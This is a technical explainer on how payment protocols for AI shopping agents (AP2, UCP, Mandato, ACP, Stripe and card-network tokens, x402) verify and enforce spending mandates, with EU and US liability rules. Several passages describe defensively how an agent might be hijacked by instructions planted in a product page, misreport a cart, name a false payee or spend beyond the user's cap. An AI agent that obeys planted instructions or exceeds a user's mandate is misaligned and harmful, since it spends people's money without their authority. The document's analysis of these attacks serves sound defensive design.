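In AP2's sneaker sample, the credential provider checks the authorisation first. It recognises both payment mandates as version 1 and finds `agent-provider-key-1` on its trusted list. It uses the key in the open mandate to verify the agent's signature on the closed one, and the hashes match. The agent signed at 02:12:50, before the open mandate expires at 03:12:37. The payment of 19900 cents is within the allowed range of 0 to 20000 cents, and Demo Merchant is on the list of allowed payees. The provider then releases a payment token.

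The merchant then runs the procedure on the checkout mandates. It hashes the cart it signed and gets NivW, which matches the value in the closed checkout mandate. The cart contains one pair of the permitted sneakers, and the merchant is on the allowlist. The merchant sends the token and the hash to its processor, which finds the same NivW in the payment mandate and collects the money.

A developer who tests software on the readable version of this sample could get a false error at step 4. That version labels the cart's entry in the closed checkout mandate with the hash FzLo, which belongs to the open checkout mandate, while the signed part lists a hash that starts with 3A9U. Verifiers should calculate the hash from the encoded text and ignore the label.

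### Five changes that should cause a refusal

| Change | First firm to refuse | Failed check |
|---|---|---|
| The price is $201 | Credential provider | Step 7: 20100 is above the cap of 20000 |
| The agent pays another merchant | Credential provider | Step 7: the payee isn't on the list |
| The agent buys two hours later | Credential provider | Step 5: the open mandate has expired |
| The cart changes after the agent signs | Merchant | Step 4: the cart's hash is no longer NivW |
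| A different key signs the closed mandates | Credential provider | Step 3: the signature doesn't match the agent's key |

Whether the $201 purchase is blocked depends most on the credential provider. The merchant would accept the order because the open checkout mandate in the sample has no price limit. The processor might catch the purchase if it repeats the constraint checks, but AP2's main rule for processors only requires them to confirm that the token belongs to the cart.

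An agent could try to pay another merchant by falsely naming Demo Merchant as the payee. The credential provider would then release a token. But the token's mandate contains the hash of Demo Merchant's cart, so the other merchant's processor should refuse the token at step 4.

Under the Universal Commerce Protocol, a cart lasts six hours unless the merchant sets another time, so it may still be valid after the mandate has expired. The merchant should therefore check the mandate's expiry as well as the cart's.

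AP2 requires the merchant to compare the mandate with the latest version of the cart. Otherwise, an agent could approve a $199 cart, add another item and complete the purchase with the old approval. The credential provider can't detect the change because it sees only the hash. It has usually released a token by the time the merchant refuses the purchase, and should then cancel the token.

A thief with a copy of the open mandate might replace the agent's key with their own. The closed mandate's signature would then match the new key and pass step 3. But the altered open mandate would no longer match the hash that the agent company signed, so it would fail at step 4.

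### Error receipts and bringing the user back

A verifier that refuses a mandate must return a signed receipt with an error code. AP2 defines four codes.

| Code | Meaning | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| `invalid_credential` | The mandate failed verification | Stop |
| `invalid_mandate` | The mandate doesn't permit this action | Stop |
| `unresolved_constraint` | The verifier can't confirm that the purchase meets every constraint | Ask the user to approve the final purchase |
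| `mandates_not_supported` | The verifier doesn't accept mandates for this action | Use an ordinary checkout |

Suppose a user's wallet adds a new constraint that permits only refundable tickets, and the merchant's software doesn't recognise it. The merchant returns `unresolved_constraint`, and the agent asks the user to come back. The trusted surface shows the exact ticket and price, and the user approves closed mandates directly. The merchant no longer needs to evaluate the constraint, since the user can see whether the ticket is refundable. If the user is asleep, the tickets may sell out before they can approve the purchase.

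It is unclear which code applies to the $201 purchase. The provider knows that the price is above the cap, which suggests `invalid_mandate`. But `unresolved_constraint` covers any case in which a verifier is "unable to verify" that the purchase conforms, and read literally, that could include this one. The choice affects the user because one code ends the purchase and the other lets them approve the extra dollar.

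A dishonest merchant could exploit `unresolved_constraint` by claiming not to understand a constraint, bringing the user back and offering the sneakers for $230. The old $200 cap wouldn't apply, because the user would be approving a new closed mandate. AP2 doesn't require the trusted surface to show the earlier limit next to the new price, although doing so would help users notice the increase.

AP2's general description of receipts uses a field called `result` with the value `success` or `error`, while the checkout and payment receipts use `status` with `Success` or `Error`. Every payment receipt also needs a `payment_id`, even if it records a refusal before any payment exists. Firms will have to agree on how to handle both issues before their software can read each other's receipts reliably.

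### How mandates travel in the Universal Commerce Protocol

AP2 defines the mandates but not the web requests that carry them. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) specifies where each document goes. UCP calls the company behind the shopping agent the "platform" and the merchant the "business".

The merchant and the platform each publish a profile that lists the features they support. If both list AP2 mandates, the merchant must sign every version of the cart it returns, and the platform must verify that signature before showing the cart to the user. To complete the purchase, the platform sends the checkout mandate in the `ap2.checkout_mandate` field. The payment mandate goes in the token field of the chosen payment method, and the merchant forwards it to its processor.

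The merchant extracts the cart from the checkout mandate, verifies its own signature on the cart and compares the identifier, totals and items with those of the current order. If the mandate belongs to a different cart, the merchant returns `mandate_scope_mismatch`. UCP's error codes are more specific than AP2's, with separate codes for a missing mandate, an expired mandate and a bad signature.

Once both sides have agreed to use mandates, neither can switch the session to an unprotected checkout. This rule prevents an attacker from deleting the mandate and completing the order without it. It also conflicts with AP2's suggestion that an agent can respond to some errors by using an ordinary checkout. To do that, the agent would presumably have to start a new session.

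The lock applies only if the platform lists mandates among its features. Otherwise, a merchant that also accepts ordinary orders would treat the agent like any other customer. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready merchants are for shopping agents, notes that mandates work only where a merchant has adopted them. To prevent purchases without a mandate, the credential provider would have to refuse to release the user's card unless it received one.

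### Why the text needs one canonical form

Web services usually exchange carts as JSON, a text format in which the order of the fields and the spaces between them don't matter. These two lines describe the same order:

```
{"total": 5400, "currency": "USD"}
{"currency":"USD","total":5400}
```

The two lines contain different characters, so they have different hashes. If the merchant signs the first line and a payment firm's software saves it as the second, the signature check fails even though nobody has changed the order.

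UCP solves this with the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), a set of rules for writing JSON in exactly one way. JCS sorts the fields by name, removes unnecessary spaces and gives numbers a standard form, so `5400.0` becomes `5400`. It converts both lines above into the second one. The merchant converts the cart to this form before signing, and each verifier converts its own copy before checking the signature.

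UCP doesn't use canonical text for signatures on ordinary web requests, because the recipient checks them immediately against the exact characters received. But a mandate may pass through a platform, a merchant, a processor and a card network, and somebody may need to verify it months later.

AP2 instead hashes the cart's encoded text exactly as the merchant signed it, and advises firms to store mandates in their encoded form. This avoids most formatting problems, as long as firms keep the original and not just a database record of its contents.

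JCS makes the format consistent but doesn't interpret the data, so it treats 199 dollars and 19900 cents as different numbers and keeps lists in their original order. It also can't exactly represent every whole number above about 9 quadrillion. Amounts in cents rarely get that large, but some blockchain tokens divide into a billion billion units, so even a hundredth of a token exceeds the limit. Software should write such amounts as text.

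### Which agent is calling and what it may spend

The merchant can use the agent's key to check that whoever signed the closed mandate is the party the open mandate authorised. A valid mandate doesn't identify the company that runs the agent, and the merchant may never have seen the key before.

Merchants want to know who is sending a request because many websites block automated visitors. Web Bot Auth, a proposal under development at the IETF, lets the operator of an automated program sign its web requests. The website looks up the operator's public key and checks the signature. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, builds on this approach for shopping agents. Eco, a stablecoin company, describes Visa's protocol as complementary to AP2 because it puts a signed statement of the agent's identity in the headers of each request.

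| | Valid mandate | No valid mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised agent | The merchant can sell within the limits | The merchant can let the agent browse but not buy under AP2 |
| Unrecognised agent | AP2 permits the sale, but the merchant may refuse | The merchant can treat the agent like any unknown bot |

A recognised agent can still make a mistake or follow a planted instruction. If Demo Merchant accepted every order from a well-known agent, the agent's reputation wouldn't stop it from buying ten pairs of sneakers. An unknown agent with a valid mandate can't exceed the user's limits if every verifier performs its checks correctly. AP2 is designed to constrain agents without having to trust them. Merchants and trusted surfaces can decide whether to work only with known agents.

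The two kinds of proof also use different keys. An operator can sign requests for millions of customers with one identity key, while the agent's key in a mandate applies to particular permissions. AP2 does not require both keys to belong to the same company. A merchant that wants to link them would need to record which operator presented each mandate.

### What a formal analysis can prove

Testing five bad purchases doesn't show that a protocol will refuse all of them, so researchers also use formal analysis. They describe a protocol's messages and rules mathematically, then try to prove that no sequence of messages leads to a forbidden result. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to four designs: AP2, the stablecoin protocol x402, the Machine Payments Protocol, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe. The analysis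 uses a program called Tamarin, according to You and colleagues.

Tamarin assumes an attacker who can read, block, change and replay every message but can't break the cryptography. The researchers state a property, such as "every accepted payment matches a mandate that the user approved". Tamarin then searches for a sequence of messages that violates it. The search can cover any number of simultaneous purchases. It may end with a proof that the property holds, end with an attack, or keep running without finding either.

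If AP2 verifiers perform all the checks and the trusted keys are safe, an attacker who can't forge signatures shouldn't be able to raise the cap from $200 to $300. AP2 doesn't guarantee the stronger property that each single-use mandate leads to at most one payment, because its check for earlier use is optional. If a formal model of AP2 lets the attacker control the agent's key, the Tamarin prover should find an attack in which a provider accepts two valid payments for the same mandate.

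The result also depends on how accurately the researchers model the protocol. A proof about AP2's rules wouldn't detect a wallet that confuses cents with dollars unless the model included that conversion. Tests of wallet mechanisms, deployed code or live payments can find different faults from a formal proof. In a comparison of related work, You et al. credit Jiang's team with a Tamarin proof but none of these tests.

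### Matching the documents in a dispute

Suppose the sneakers arrive and the user complains to the bank. AP2 gives a procedure for putting the documents back together:

1. Repeat the merchant's checks on the checkout mandate.
2. Calculate the hash of the signed cart again.
3. Check that the checkout receipt contains the hash of the closed checkout mandate.
4. Check the payment mandate against the hash of the cart.
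5. Check that the payment receipt contains the hash of the closed payment mandate.

The bank may not have all these documents. The merchant and the agent can supply the checkout mandate and its receipt, while the credential provider, network, processor and agent can supply the payment documents. The bank could use the `transaction_id` in the payment mandate to request the matching checkout mandate, but AP2 doesn't yet define an automated way to do this. It also doesn't specify how long firms must keep the documents. Firms would also need to keep old public keys, because a merchant may have replaced its signing key since the purchase.

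The procedure may also miss an overpayment. For the payment mandate, it refers to the processor's rules, which only require the payment token to belong to the cart. Read literally, the procedure doesn't require anyone to compare the amount with the cap again. An investigator should also repeat the credential provider's checks.

| Complaint | What the signed documents show | What else the bank may need |
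|---|---|---|
| "I never approved this agent" | Which key signed the open mandates | The agent company's record of the approval |
| "It spent too much" | The cap was $200 and the payment was $199 | Nothing, if $200 was the limit the user approved |
| "I asked for a size 10" | The mandate permits only a size 9 | The original conversation with the agent |
| "The sneakers never arrived" | The merchant accepted the order | A delivery record |
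| "The shop won't take them back" | The terms in the signed cart | The return policy on the day of purchase |

The last complaint shows why investigators should read the encoded cart. The readable version of AP2's sample includes "30-day returns", but the encoded text that the merchant signed doesn't. It has only links to the merchant's privacy policy and terms of service, and the merchant could change those pages without affecting the signature.

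In an unattended purchase, the user sees the limits but never the final cart, so AP2 goes too far in concluding that, after a successful check, the documents can serve as evidence of what the user and each role saw. A valid signature also doesn't show that the mandate matched the request. *Get In, Decide, Prove* likewise describes mandates as strong evidence only for the facts signed in them. It points to a proposal called RAILS, which would record the task and the criteria for completing it before the agent starts. For the sneakers, "US women's size 10" could be one of those criteria. An investigator could then compare the delivered pair with the request as well as with the mandate.

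### EU rules on the amount and payee

EU law already requires something similar to a closed mandate for many online payments. Under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), banks must usually verify the payer with two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint. For remote payments, a rule called dynamic linking also requires the bank to show the payer the amount and payee, and to create an authentication code that works only for that amount and payee.

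A closed mandate that the user approves in person fits this rule well because it specifies the exact amount and merchant. But the bank is responsible for the authentication, so a fingerprint check in the agent company's app doesn't satisfy the rule unless the bank has arranged to rely on it.

An open mandate such as "up to €200 at one of five shops" fits less well because it specifies neither the final amount nor the payee. EU rules allow card payments whose final amount is unknown, but the user must approve the exact sum the bank will reserve. This exception could cover a €200 hold at one shop, but not a choice of five shops.

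Banks can skip the two-factor check for many payments of up to €30, within limits on repeated use, and for payees the customer has put on a trusted list with the bank. Payments that a merchant initiates under an earlier agreement, such as a subscription, generally don't need a new check either, although the customer must authenticate when setting up the agreement online. It is unclear whether an agent's purchase would count as merchant-initiated, because the agent acts for the buyer and decides when to buy.

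Under PSD2, if a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank has to show that the payment was authenticated and correctly recorded. A record that somebody used the payment method isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. A valid mandate would strengthen the bank's case but wouldn't automatically settle it.

In November 2025, the European Parliament and the EU's member states provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation to replace much of PSD2. The new regulation has a long transition period, so PSD2's rules still apply in late 2026.

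### US rules on unauthorised payments

US federal law focuses on who is liable for an unauthorised transfer, and has no general rule that ties authentication to a specific amount and payee. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, contains the main rules for debit cards and bank transfers. It defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it.

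If a thief steals an agent's key and buys sneakers for themselves, the payment probably counts as an unauthorised transfer. After a card theft, the consumer usually loses at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning about the theft, and up to $500 if they report it later. They can be liable for more if they don't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it. In court, the bank has to prove that the transfer was authorised.

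Liability is harder to determine when an agent goes beyond its instructions. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a consumer who gives someone a card and permission to use it is fully liable if that person exceeds the permission, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The commentary gives a family member and a co-worker as examples, and Regulation E doesn't specify how the rule applies to software.

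If a credential provider approves a $201 payment under a $200 mandate, the consumer could reasonably argue that the provider knew the agent had no authority to make it, because the provider can see the limit. When a family member overspends, by contrast, the bank usually doesn't know what limit the consumer set.

The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if a criminal obtained the card or account details through fraud. An attacker who hijacks an agent by planting instructions in a product page may never obtain those details, because the agent makes the payment. A court would have to decide whether deceiving the agent counts as defrauding the consumer.

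Credit cards fall under separate rules in Regulation Z, which caps the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. Use isn't unauthorised, though, if the person using the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". A cardholder who connects a card to a shopping agent will often have given the agent at least apparent authority.

Regulation Z also lets cardholders dispute a charge for goods that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed. This would help if Demo Merchant sent different sneakers from those in the signed cart. It probably wouldn't help if the user had asked the agent for a size 10, but the signed cart listed a size 9 and the merchant sent that pair. The user would then have to rely on the merchant's return policy or seek compensation from the company behind the agent.

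## Enforcement by gateways, wallet providers and card issuers

Dispute rules apply after a payment has gone wrong. To prevent a bad payment, a firm has to check the mandate and control something the payment depends on, such as the card number or the account. A merchant that finds a mistake in a checkout mandate can refuse its own sale, but it can't stop the agent from paying someone else.

FARIGATE, a gateway that verifies AP2 mandates, stores budget and recurrence limits in its evidence files but doesn't yet block payments that break them. An agent with a $1,000 budget could therefore spend $1,200 through it. The evidence files would help in a dispute, but only after the money had been spent.

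### Who can refuse a card payment

In the $199 sneaker purchase, the agent's payment request might go through a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools, before it reaches the credential provider. The merchant's processor later sends the charge through the card network to the issuer.

| Point | What it receives | What it can refuse | What an attacker who controls it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
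| Gateway | The tool's name and the details the agent entered | Any tool call that passes through it | Make any call the tools accept |
| Credential provider | The payment mandates | A payment token | Release tokens without a valid mandate |
| Payment processor | The token, the amount and the hash of the cart | A charge outside the token's limits | Ignore limits that only the processor enforces |
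| Card network | The token, the amount and the merchant's details, sometimes with a mandate | A charge that doesn't match the token or the recorded instructions | Forward charges it should have refused |
| Issuer | The amount, the merchant and the type of business | Any charge to the card | Approve any charge to the card |

A gateway can refuse a payment before it reaches any other firm, but the refusal only stops an agent that has no other way to pay. An agent with access to a web browser and a saved card could bypass the gateway by filling in an ordinary checkout form.

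The credential provider acts before the merchant charges anything, so it can't see the final amount. If it approves $199 and releases an unrestricted card number, the merchant could charge $400. The provider therefore has to put its decision into the token, and another firm has to enforce it later.

The issuer has the last chance to stop a payment, but usually knows the least about the user's instructions. AP2 gives it no role in checking mandates. If an attacker takes over the credential provider and releases a token for $2,000, the issuer has no record of the user's $200 cap and may approve the charge. It may not even know that an agent is involved. PYMNTS reports that EMVCo has suggested adding indicators to card payments to identify agent purchases, possibly along with changes to payment tokens.

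A hacked gateway is less dangerous if the credential provider verifies the user's signature itself, because the attacker still can't raise the signed cap. If the provider relies on the gateway's verification instead, the attacker only has to defeat one check.

### Mandato's signed permissions

Racioppi (2026) describes Mandato, a gateway that checks every tool call against a signed mandate. It works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools, and covers any kind of action, including payments. The agent connects to Mandato as if it were the tool, and the real tools accept connections only from Mandato.

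A mandate in this system has eight parts:

```
M = (id, P, A, Σ, Γ, V, D, σ_P)
```

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| `id` | A unique identifier |
| `P` | The principal, meaning the person or organisation that gives the permission |
| `A` | The agent's key, software deployment and model version |
| `Σ` | A list of grants, each permitting one tool or family of tools |
| `Γ` | Conditions such as the time of day, the session and the purpose |
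| `V` | The period of validity |
| `D` | Whether the agent may pass on part of its authority, and how far |
| `σ_P` | The principal's signature over all the other parts |

Unlike AP2, Mandato names the model version as well as the agent's key, so an upgrade would presumably require a new signature.

Each grant has the form `g = (τ, Π, κ, q)`: a tool, limits on its parameters, an oversight class and an optional quota. A grant for the sneaker purchase might look like this:

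```
tool:       pay_merchant
parameters: currency = "usd"
            amount from 0 to 20000
            payee in {merchant_1}
            tip absent
oversight:  auto
quota:      20000 in total while the mandate is valid
```

A payment of 19900 cents passes. A second one fails because the total would be 39800, although each payment is below the per-payment limit.

The language for parameter limits is deliberately small. A limit can require an exact value, a value from a list, a number within a range, an identifier with a given prefix, or the presence or absence of a field. Limits can't contain programs, so the gateway can evaluate them quickly and explain each decision in one line per limit.

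Each limit covers one parameter, so the language can't multiply a price by a quantity. If a tool takes a unit price and a quantity instead of a total, a price limit of $200 would permit five pairs at $199 each unless the mandate also fixed the quantity at one. The gateway can limit products only if the tool has a parameter for them.

### Automatic, confirm and forbid

The oversight class determines what the gateway does with a call that fits the grant. The gateway lets an `auto` call through. It pauses a `confirm` call and shows a person the proposed action next to the mandate clause that requires approval. It refuses a `forbid` call and keeps a record. It also refuses any call that no grant covers.

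Under Racioppi's decision rule for Mandato, an automatic grant can override a prohibition. The rule permits a call if any matching grant is `auto`, and asks for confirmation only if none is. Suppose one grant automatically permits payments of up to $200, and another forbids all payments to a particular shop. A $150 payment to that shop matches both grants, so the rule as written permits it. Many access-control systems avoid this problem by letting a prohibition override any permission. With Mandato, whoever writes the mandate would have to exclude the shop from the automatic grant.

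Quotas can limit the number of calls or the total amount spent. An agent may also pass a narrower mandate to another agent, if the principal allows it. The second mandate can't add tools, extend the deadline or change `confirm` to `auto`. But if an agent with a $200 quota gives each of two helpers the full quota, they could spend $400 between them unless the gateway counts their payments together. How quotas should work with delegation is one of six open design questions.

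In Mandato, the gateway refuses every call if it hasn't updated its list of revoked mandates within a set time. With a five-minute limit, an agent could use a revoked mandate for only about five minutes, but an outage in the revocation service would also block legitimate purchases.

### The chained log and the planned evaluation

Mandato records every decision with the time, the tool call, the mandate and the result of each check. It can store a hash in place of sensitive details. Each record also contains a hash that depends on the previous one:

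```
hash of record 500 = H(hash of record 499, contents of record 500)
```

If somebody edits record 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes that follow. The company running the gateway could recalculate all of these hashes, so Mandato periodically obtains an outside timestamp for a hash that covers a batch of records. The company could still delete or rewrite records made since the last timestamp. More frequent timestamps would shorten the time during which records can be changed this way.

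The August 2026 paper has no test results because Mandato is still being built. The design has more than 170 numbered requirements and 22 use cases, and the planned evaluation has five parts.

| Planned test | What it measures | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Added delay with 10, 100 and 1,000 grants, and with recorded real tool calls | For 95% of automatic decisions, at most 5% of the median time a tool takes |
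| Complete records | The share of tool calls in the log when parts of the system fail | 100% |
| Log verification | The time and computing resources needed to check 1 million records | None given |
| Human oversight | How long people take to confirm a call, and how often they abandon it | None given |
| Expressiveness | The share of customers' real permissions that the limit language can express | None given |

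For a tool that takes 400 milliseconds, the speed target allows a delay of 20 milliseconds. That seems achievable, since eBay's checkpoint for reused mandates took about 3.8 milliseconds per request, although Mandato does more work. The expressiveness test probably matters more for shopping, because a fast gateway isn't much use if people can't write the limits they want.

Even a complete version would not prevent every bad purchase. In Racioppi's worst case, an attacker who hijacks the agent uses everything the mandate permits. Racioppi also excludes calls that satisfy every limit but misuse the permission.

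### Scoped payment tokens in the Agentic Commerce Protocol

A gateway can block a payment request, but it cannot control what the merchant does with a card number. Scoped payment tokens limit the charge itself. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), the standard behind checkout in ChatGPT, uses these tokens for card payments. xpay's *ACP* lists OpenAI, Stripe and Meta as the protocol's maintainers and dates its stable version to 17 April 2026.

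In OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the user saves a card in ChatGPT and checks out. OpenAI sends the card details to the merchant's payment processor along with an allowance, which is a set of limits on how the merchant may use the card. The processor stores the card and returns a token. OpenAI forwards the token to the merchant, which uses it to collect the payment.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* reference requires the allowance to specify a reason, maximum amount, currency, checkout session, merchant and expiry time. The only permitted reason is `one_time`. If OpenAI receives no answer and repeats a request, an identifier on the request prevents the processor from creating a second token.

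The processor usually enforces the allowance, but OpenAI also lets some large merchants store the card details in their own systems and enforce the limits on their own charges. If such a merchant ignored a $199 maximum and charged $400, no independent processor would hold the allowance, and the issuer would have to catch the overcharge without knowing the limit. OpenAI prefers network tokens, which replace the card number with a substitute from the card network, but also allows the original card number.

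The user doesn't sign the allowance. OpenAI can sign the request, but that signature only protects the message to the processor. Adyen, a payment processor, uses HMAC for this signature, which depends on a secret that both companies share. Adyen can use the signature to check that the request came from OpenAI, but a bank can't use it to tell which of the two companies wrote the text, or whether the user approved it.

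### Stripe's shared payment tokens

Stripe uses shared payment tokens. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the agent creates a token from the user's payment method and shares it with the seller, who can see the card's brand and last four digits but not its full number. The agent can revoke the token at any time, after which Stripe refuses new payments with it.

Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* requires a maximum amount and currency, but the expiry time is optional. The example token has a $10 maximum and lasts 24 hours. The token also records how much the seller has captured. A credential provider could use this figure to return unspent money to a budget, which AP2's receipts don't allow.

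The request to create a token has no dedicated field for a mandate, so Stripe can enforce the limits it receives but can't tell whether the user approved them. If a hijacked agent requests a token with a $2,000 limit, Stripe will enforce that limit even if the user approved less. Somebody has to compare the request with the mandate before Stripe creates the token.

Shared payment tokens may also support repeated payments. Stripe's preview software library includes an interval after which the amount limit resets. A user could then set a grocery allowance of $300 a month, which AP2's budget can't do, although a token for one seller wouldn't cover several supermarkets.

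A token's limits apply only to charges that use it. Lago's *Shared Payment Tokens* explains how Lago, a billing company, uses the tokens to collect payment on invoices for purchases by agents. If the customer already has a card saved in the seller's Stripe account, Lago charges that card and ignores the token. A user could approve a token capped at $50 and still be charged $80 on the saved card.

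### Mastercard's and Visa's tokens

Card networks can enforce limits at many merchants because the charges already pass through the networks. Mastercard describes its agentic tokens as secure credentials with programmable controls on each transaction. Separate "purchase intent data" can include the cart, transaction limits and the validity period. Legal Context Protocol's *Mastercard Agent Pay and Verifiable Intent* says some merchants can accept the tokens without new software, because a temporary code for each payment fits into the standard card fields. These merchants may not read or check a mandate.

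Stripe can obtain payment tokens for an agent from Mastercard or Visa. American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* quotes a Stripe executive who describes them as "scoped to the customer's intent" and usable at many merchants. The network then verifies the token and handles the authorisation. Such a token suits a user who hasn't chosen a merchant, but it gives the agent more freedom than a token for one merchant.

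Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) describes a pilot in which the agent registers the user's instructions before requesting payment details. Visa calls each set of instructions a "mandate", but it is an entry in a web request that the user doesn't sign. The entry must include a decline threshold, an expiry time and a description, and can also include the merchant and quantity. The agent must report how and when the user's identity was verified, both when it registers the instructions and when it changes them.

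One of Visa's example requests is for black running shoes in size 10.5 for up to $150. The limit can go into the decline threshold as a number, but the colour and size go into the description as ordinary text. When the agent later asks for payment details, it must provide the merchant's name and the exact amount, while the list of products is optional. Software can easily check that a price of $140 is within the limit, but can't reliably check that the shoes match the description.

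Visa says that if everything matches, it then sends the transaction to the issuer, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*. Users can also require the agent to ask before spending above a chosen amount or buying from an unfamiliar seller.

| | ACP allowance | Stripe shared payment token | Mastercard agentic token | Visa Intelligent Commerce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
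| Amount | Required maximum | Required maximum | Programmable controls and intent data | Required decline threshold |
| Merchant | Required | Seller identifiers | Can work at many sellers | Optional at first, required before payment |
| Expiry | Required | Optional | Validity period in the intent data | Required |
| Items | No field | No field | Cart contents in the intent data | Description required, product list optional |
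| Who enforces the limits | Processor or merchant's own system | Stripe | Network and issuer | Visa, followed by the issuer's own checks |

### Turning the $200 mandate into a token

AP2 doesn't define how a credential provider should convert a mandate into an ACP allowance. For the sneaker purchase, the result could look like this:

```
{
  "reason": "one_time",
  "max_amount": 19900,
  "currency": "usd",
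  "checkout_session_id": "cs_sneakers",
  "merchant_id": "demo_merchant",
  "expires_at": "2026-04-28T03:12:37Z"
}
```

| Limit in the mandates | Field in the allowance | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| At most $200 | `max_amount` | Yes, and the provider can lower it to the actual price |
| Only Demo Merchant | `merchant_id` | Yes, if both identifiers refer to the same shop |
| Expires at 03:12:37 | `expires_at` | Yes, if the provider copies the time |
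| One pair of gold sneakers | None | No |
| The exact signed cart | `checkout_session_id` | Partly, because the session's contents can change |
| Only this agent may use the permission | None | No, because the merchant uses the token |

The provider should set the maximum to $199, the amount in the closed mandate, rather than the $200 cap. The difference here is only a dollar, but if the user had allowed up to $500, copying the cap would let the merchant charge an extra $301 for the same sneakers. Stripe likewise expects the agent to match the token's maximum to the price.

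The session identifier is weaker than AP2's hash of the cart. If the merchant replaces the sneakers with $199 headphones in the same session, the amount, merchant and session still match. The cart hash would change, so the processor could detect the substitution if it also received the payment mandate. A provider that converts the mandate into an allowance and discards the original loses this protection.

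A shared budget doesn't fit into a one-time token either, so the provider still has to keep the running total itself.

The issuer wouldn't notice the headphones, because it normally doesn't receive a list of products. Mastercard's purchase intent data could give card companies more detail, but the issuer would still need software to compare the products with the user's limits.

A wallet could check the items before it releases the token. *Agentic checkout* documents one such wallet, which retrieves the cart directly from the merchant instead of relying on the agent's copy. It then checks the product categories, item prices, the merchant's web domain and the total. This prevents the agent from misreporting the cart, but the merchant still could. The wallet provider also learns what the user buys, which AP2's split between checkout and payment mandates is meant to avoid.

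### Spending controls without a signed mandate

Card companies can limit spending through account settings, without a mandate. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* lets businesses create single-use cards, restrict the types of merchant and set limits on how much and how often a customer can spend. A business can also approve or decline each charge itself as the request arrives. It could use the card's stored data to find the relevant mandate and apply its limits.

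If a business sets no spending limit on a new card, Stripe applies a default of $500 a day. Each charge also has a limit of $10,000. Stripe may take up to 30 seconds to add a payment to the running total, so four $200 charges within ten seconds could all pass, for a total of $800 despite the $500 limit. This delay doesn't affect limits on individual charges.

In *Giving agents the ability to pay*, Hill describes how an agent submits a spending request to Link, Stripe's consumer wallet, and the user reviews it in the app. If the user approves, Link gives the agent a one-time card or a shared payment token, which Link can restrict by amount, currency and merchant. The user currently has to approve each request, but Stripe plans to let users set limits within which an agent can pay without asking.

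A one-time card works at ordinary online shops, but mandates work fully only where merchants and payment firms support them. Account settings may therefore provide most of the practical protection for a user with one wallet and one card.

| | Account setting | Signed mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Can it stop a payment? | Yes, through the company that controls the card | Only if a company that can refuse the payment checks it |
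| Who can verify the limit? | The card or wallet company | Any firm that receives the mandate and trusts the signing key |
| Who can change it? | Anyone with sufficient access to the account | Nobody, without a new signature |
| What is the evidence in a dispute? | The company's records | The signed text and the records of how the user approved it |

The signature is most useful when one company sets the limit and another enforces it. For instance, a user might approve a $200 cap in a shopping app while a separate wallet provider releases the money. A signed mandate lets the wallet provider check the cap directly, whereas with only an account setting it would have to rely on the app's report.

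A signature also helps if the wallet company changes its records. Suppose the user set a limit of $200 and the company later claims it was $2,000. If the user signed the $200 mandate with their own key and kept a copy, the company can't alter that copy to match its claim. If the company signed the mandate with its key, it could produce a second document with the higher limit. The user's copy would still be evidence, but an investigator would have to work out which version the user approved.

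The two methods can work together. AP2 doesn't require the credential provider to refuse a second purchase under the sneaker mandate. But if the user's card has a daily limit of $250, the issuer can decline the second $199 charge without reading the mandate. The same limit would block an unrelated $80 grocery order later that day, so users would need to set it high enough for their normal spending or give the agent a separate card.

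## Enforcement on stablecoin payments

A card issuer can decline a charge, but nobody approves each purchase in a stablecoin payment. The token's smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, records who owns the coins and moves them when it receives a valid signature. The contract does not receive the mandate, so if the wallet leaves a limit out of the signed payment, the user has to rely on the agent, the merchant and the firms between them to respect that limit.

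### An x402 payment from request to settlement

The x402 protocol takes its name from the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". It adds a payment to an ordinary web request, so an agent can buy a single piece of data without opening an account. x402's *Payment Schemes* uses weather data as an example, at a price of 1,000 units of USDC. Each unit is a millionth of a dollar, so the data costs a tenth of a cent. Following the sequence in Coinbase's *How x402 works*, the purchase runs like this:

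1. The agent requests the weather data.
2. The merchant's server replies with code 402 and its terms: the amount, the coin, the blockchain, the address to pay and a time limit of 60 seconds.
3. The wallet signs a payment on those terms, and the agent repeats the request with the signed payment attached.
4. The server asks a facilitator to check the payment.
5. The server prepares the data.
6. The facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
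7. The token contract moves the money, and the server sends the data.

The facilitator never holds the money, according to Cloudflare, which supports x402 in its developer tools. The facilitator checks the payment against the merchant's terms, not the mandate, so its approval doesn't show that the payment is within the user's limits.

This example uses x402's "exact" scheme, in which the buyer signs for a fixed price. Another scheme, "upto", lets the buyer sign for a maximum and the merchant charge for actual use. Circle, which issues USDC, points out that x402 defines only the negotiation. The payment method determines how the money moves, and therefore which limits the blockchain enforces.

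### What the token contract checks

For USDC, x402's *Exact* gives EIP-3009 as the default method. Kim, Britz and Knott proposed this standard in *ERC-3009* (2020), and both names are in use. The payer signs six fields:

```
from         the payer's address
to           the payee's address
value        the amount
validAfter   the payment is valid only after this time
validBefore  the payment is valid only before this time
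nonce        a 32-byte value that works once
```

The signature also covers the token contract's address and the blockchain's ID number, so nobody can use the signature for another coin or on another network. When the contract receives the signed payment, it checks the time, the nonce and the signature. It then marks the nonce as used and moves exactly the signed amount to the signed address.

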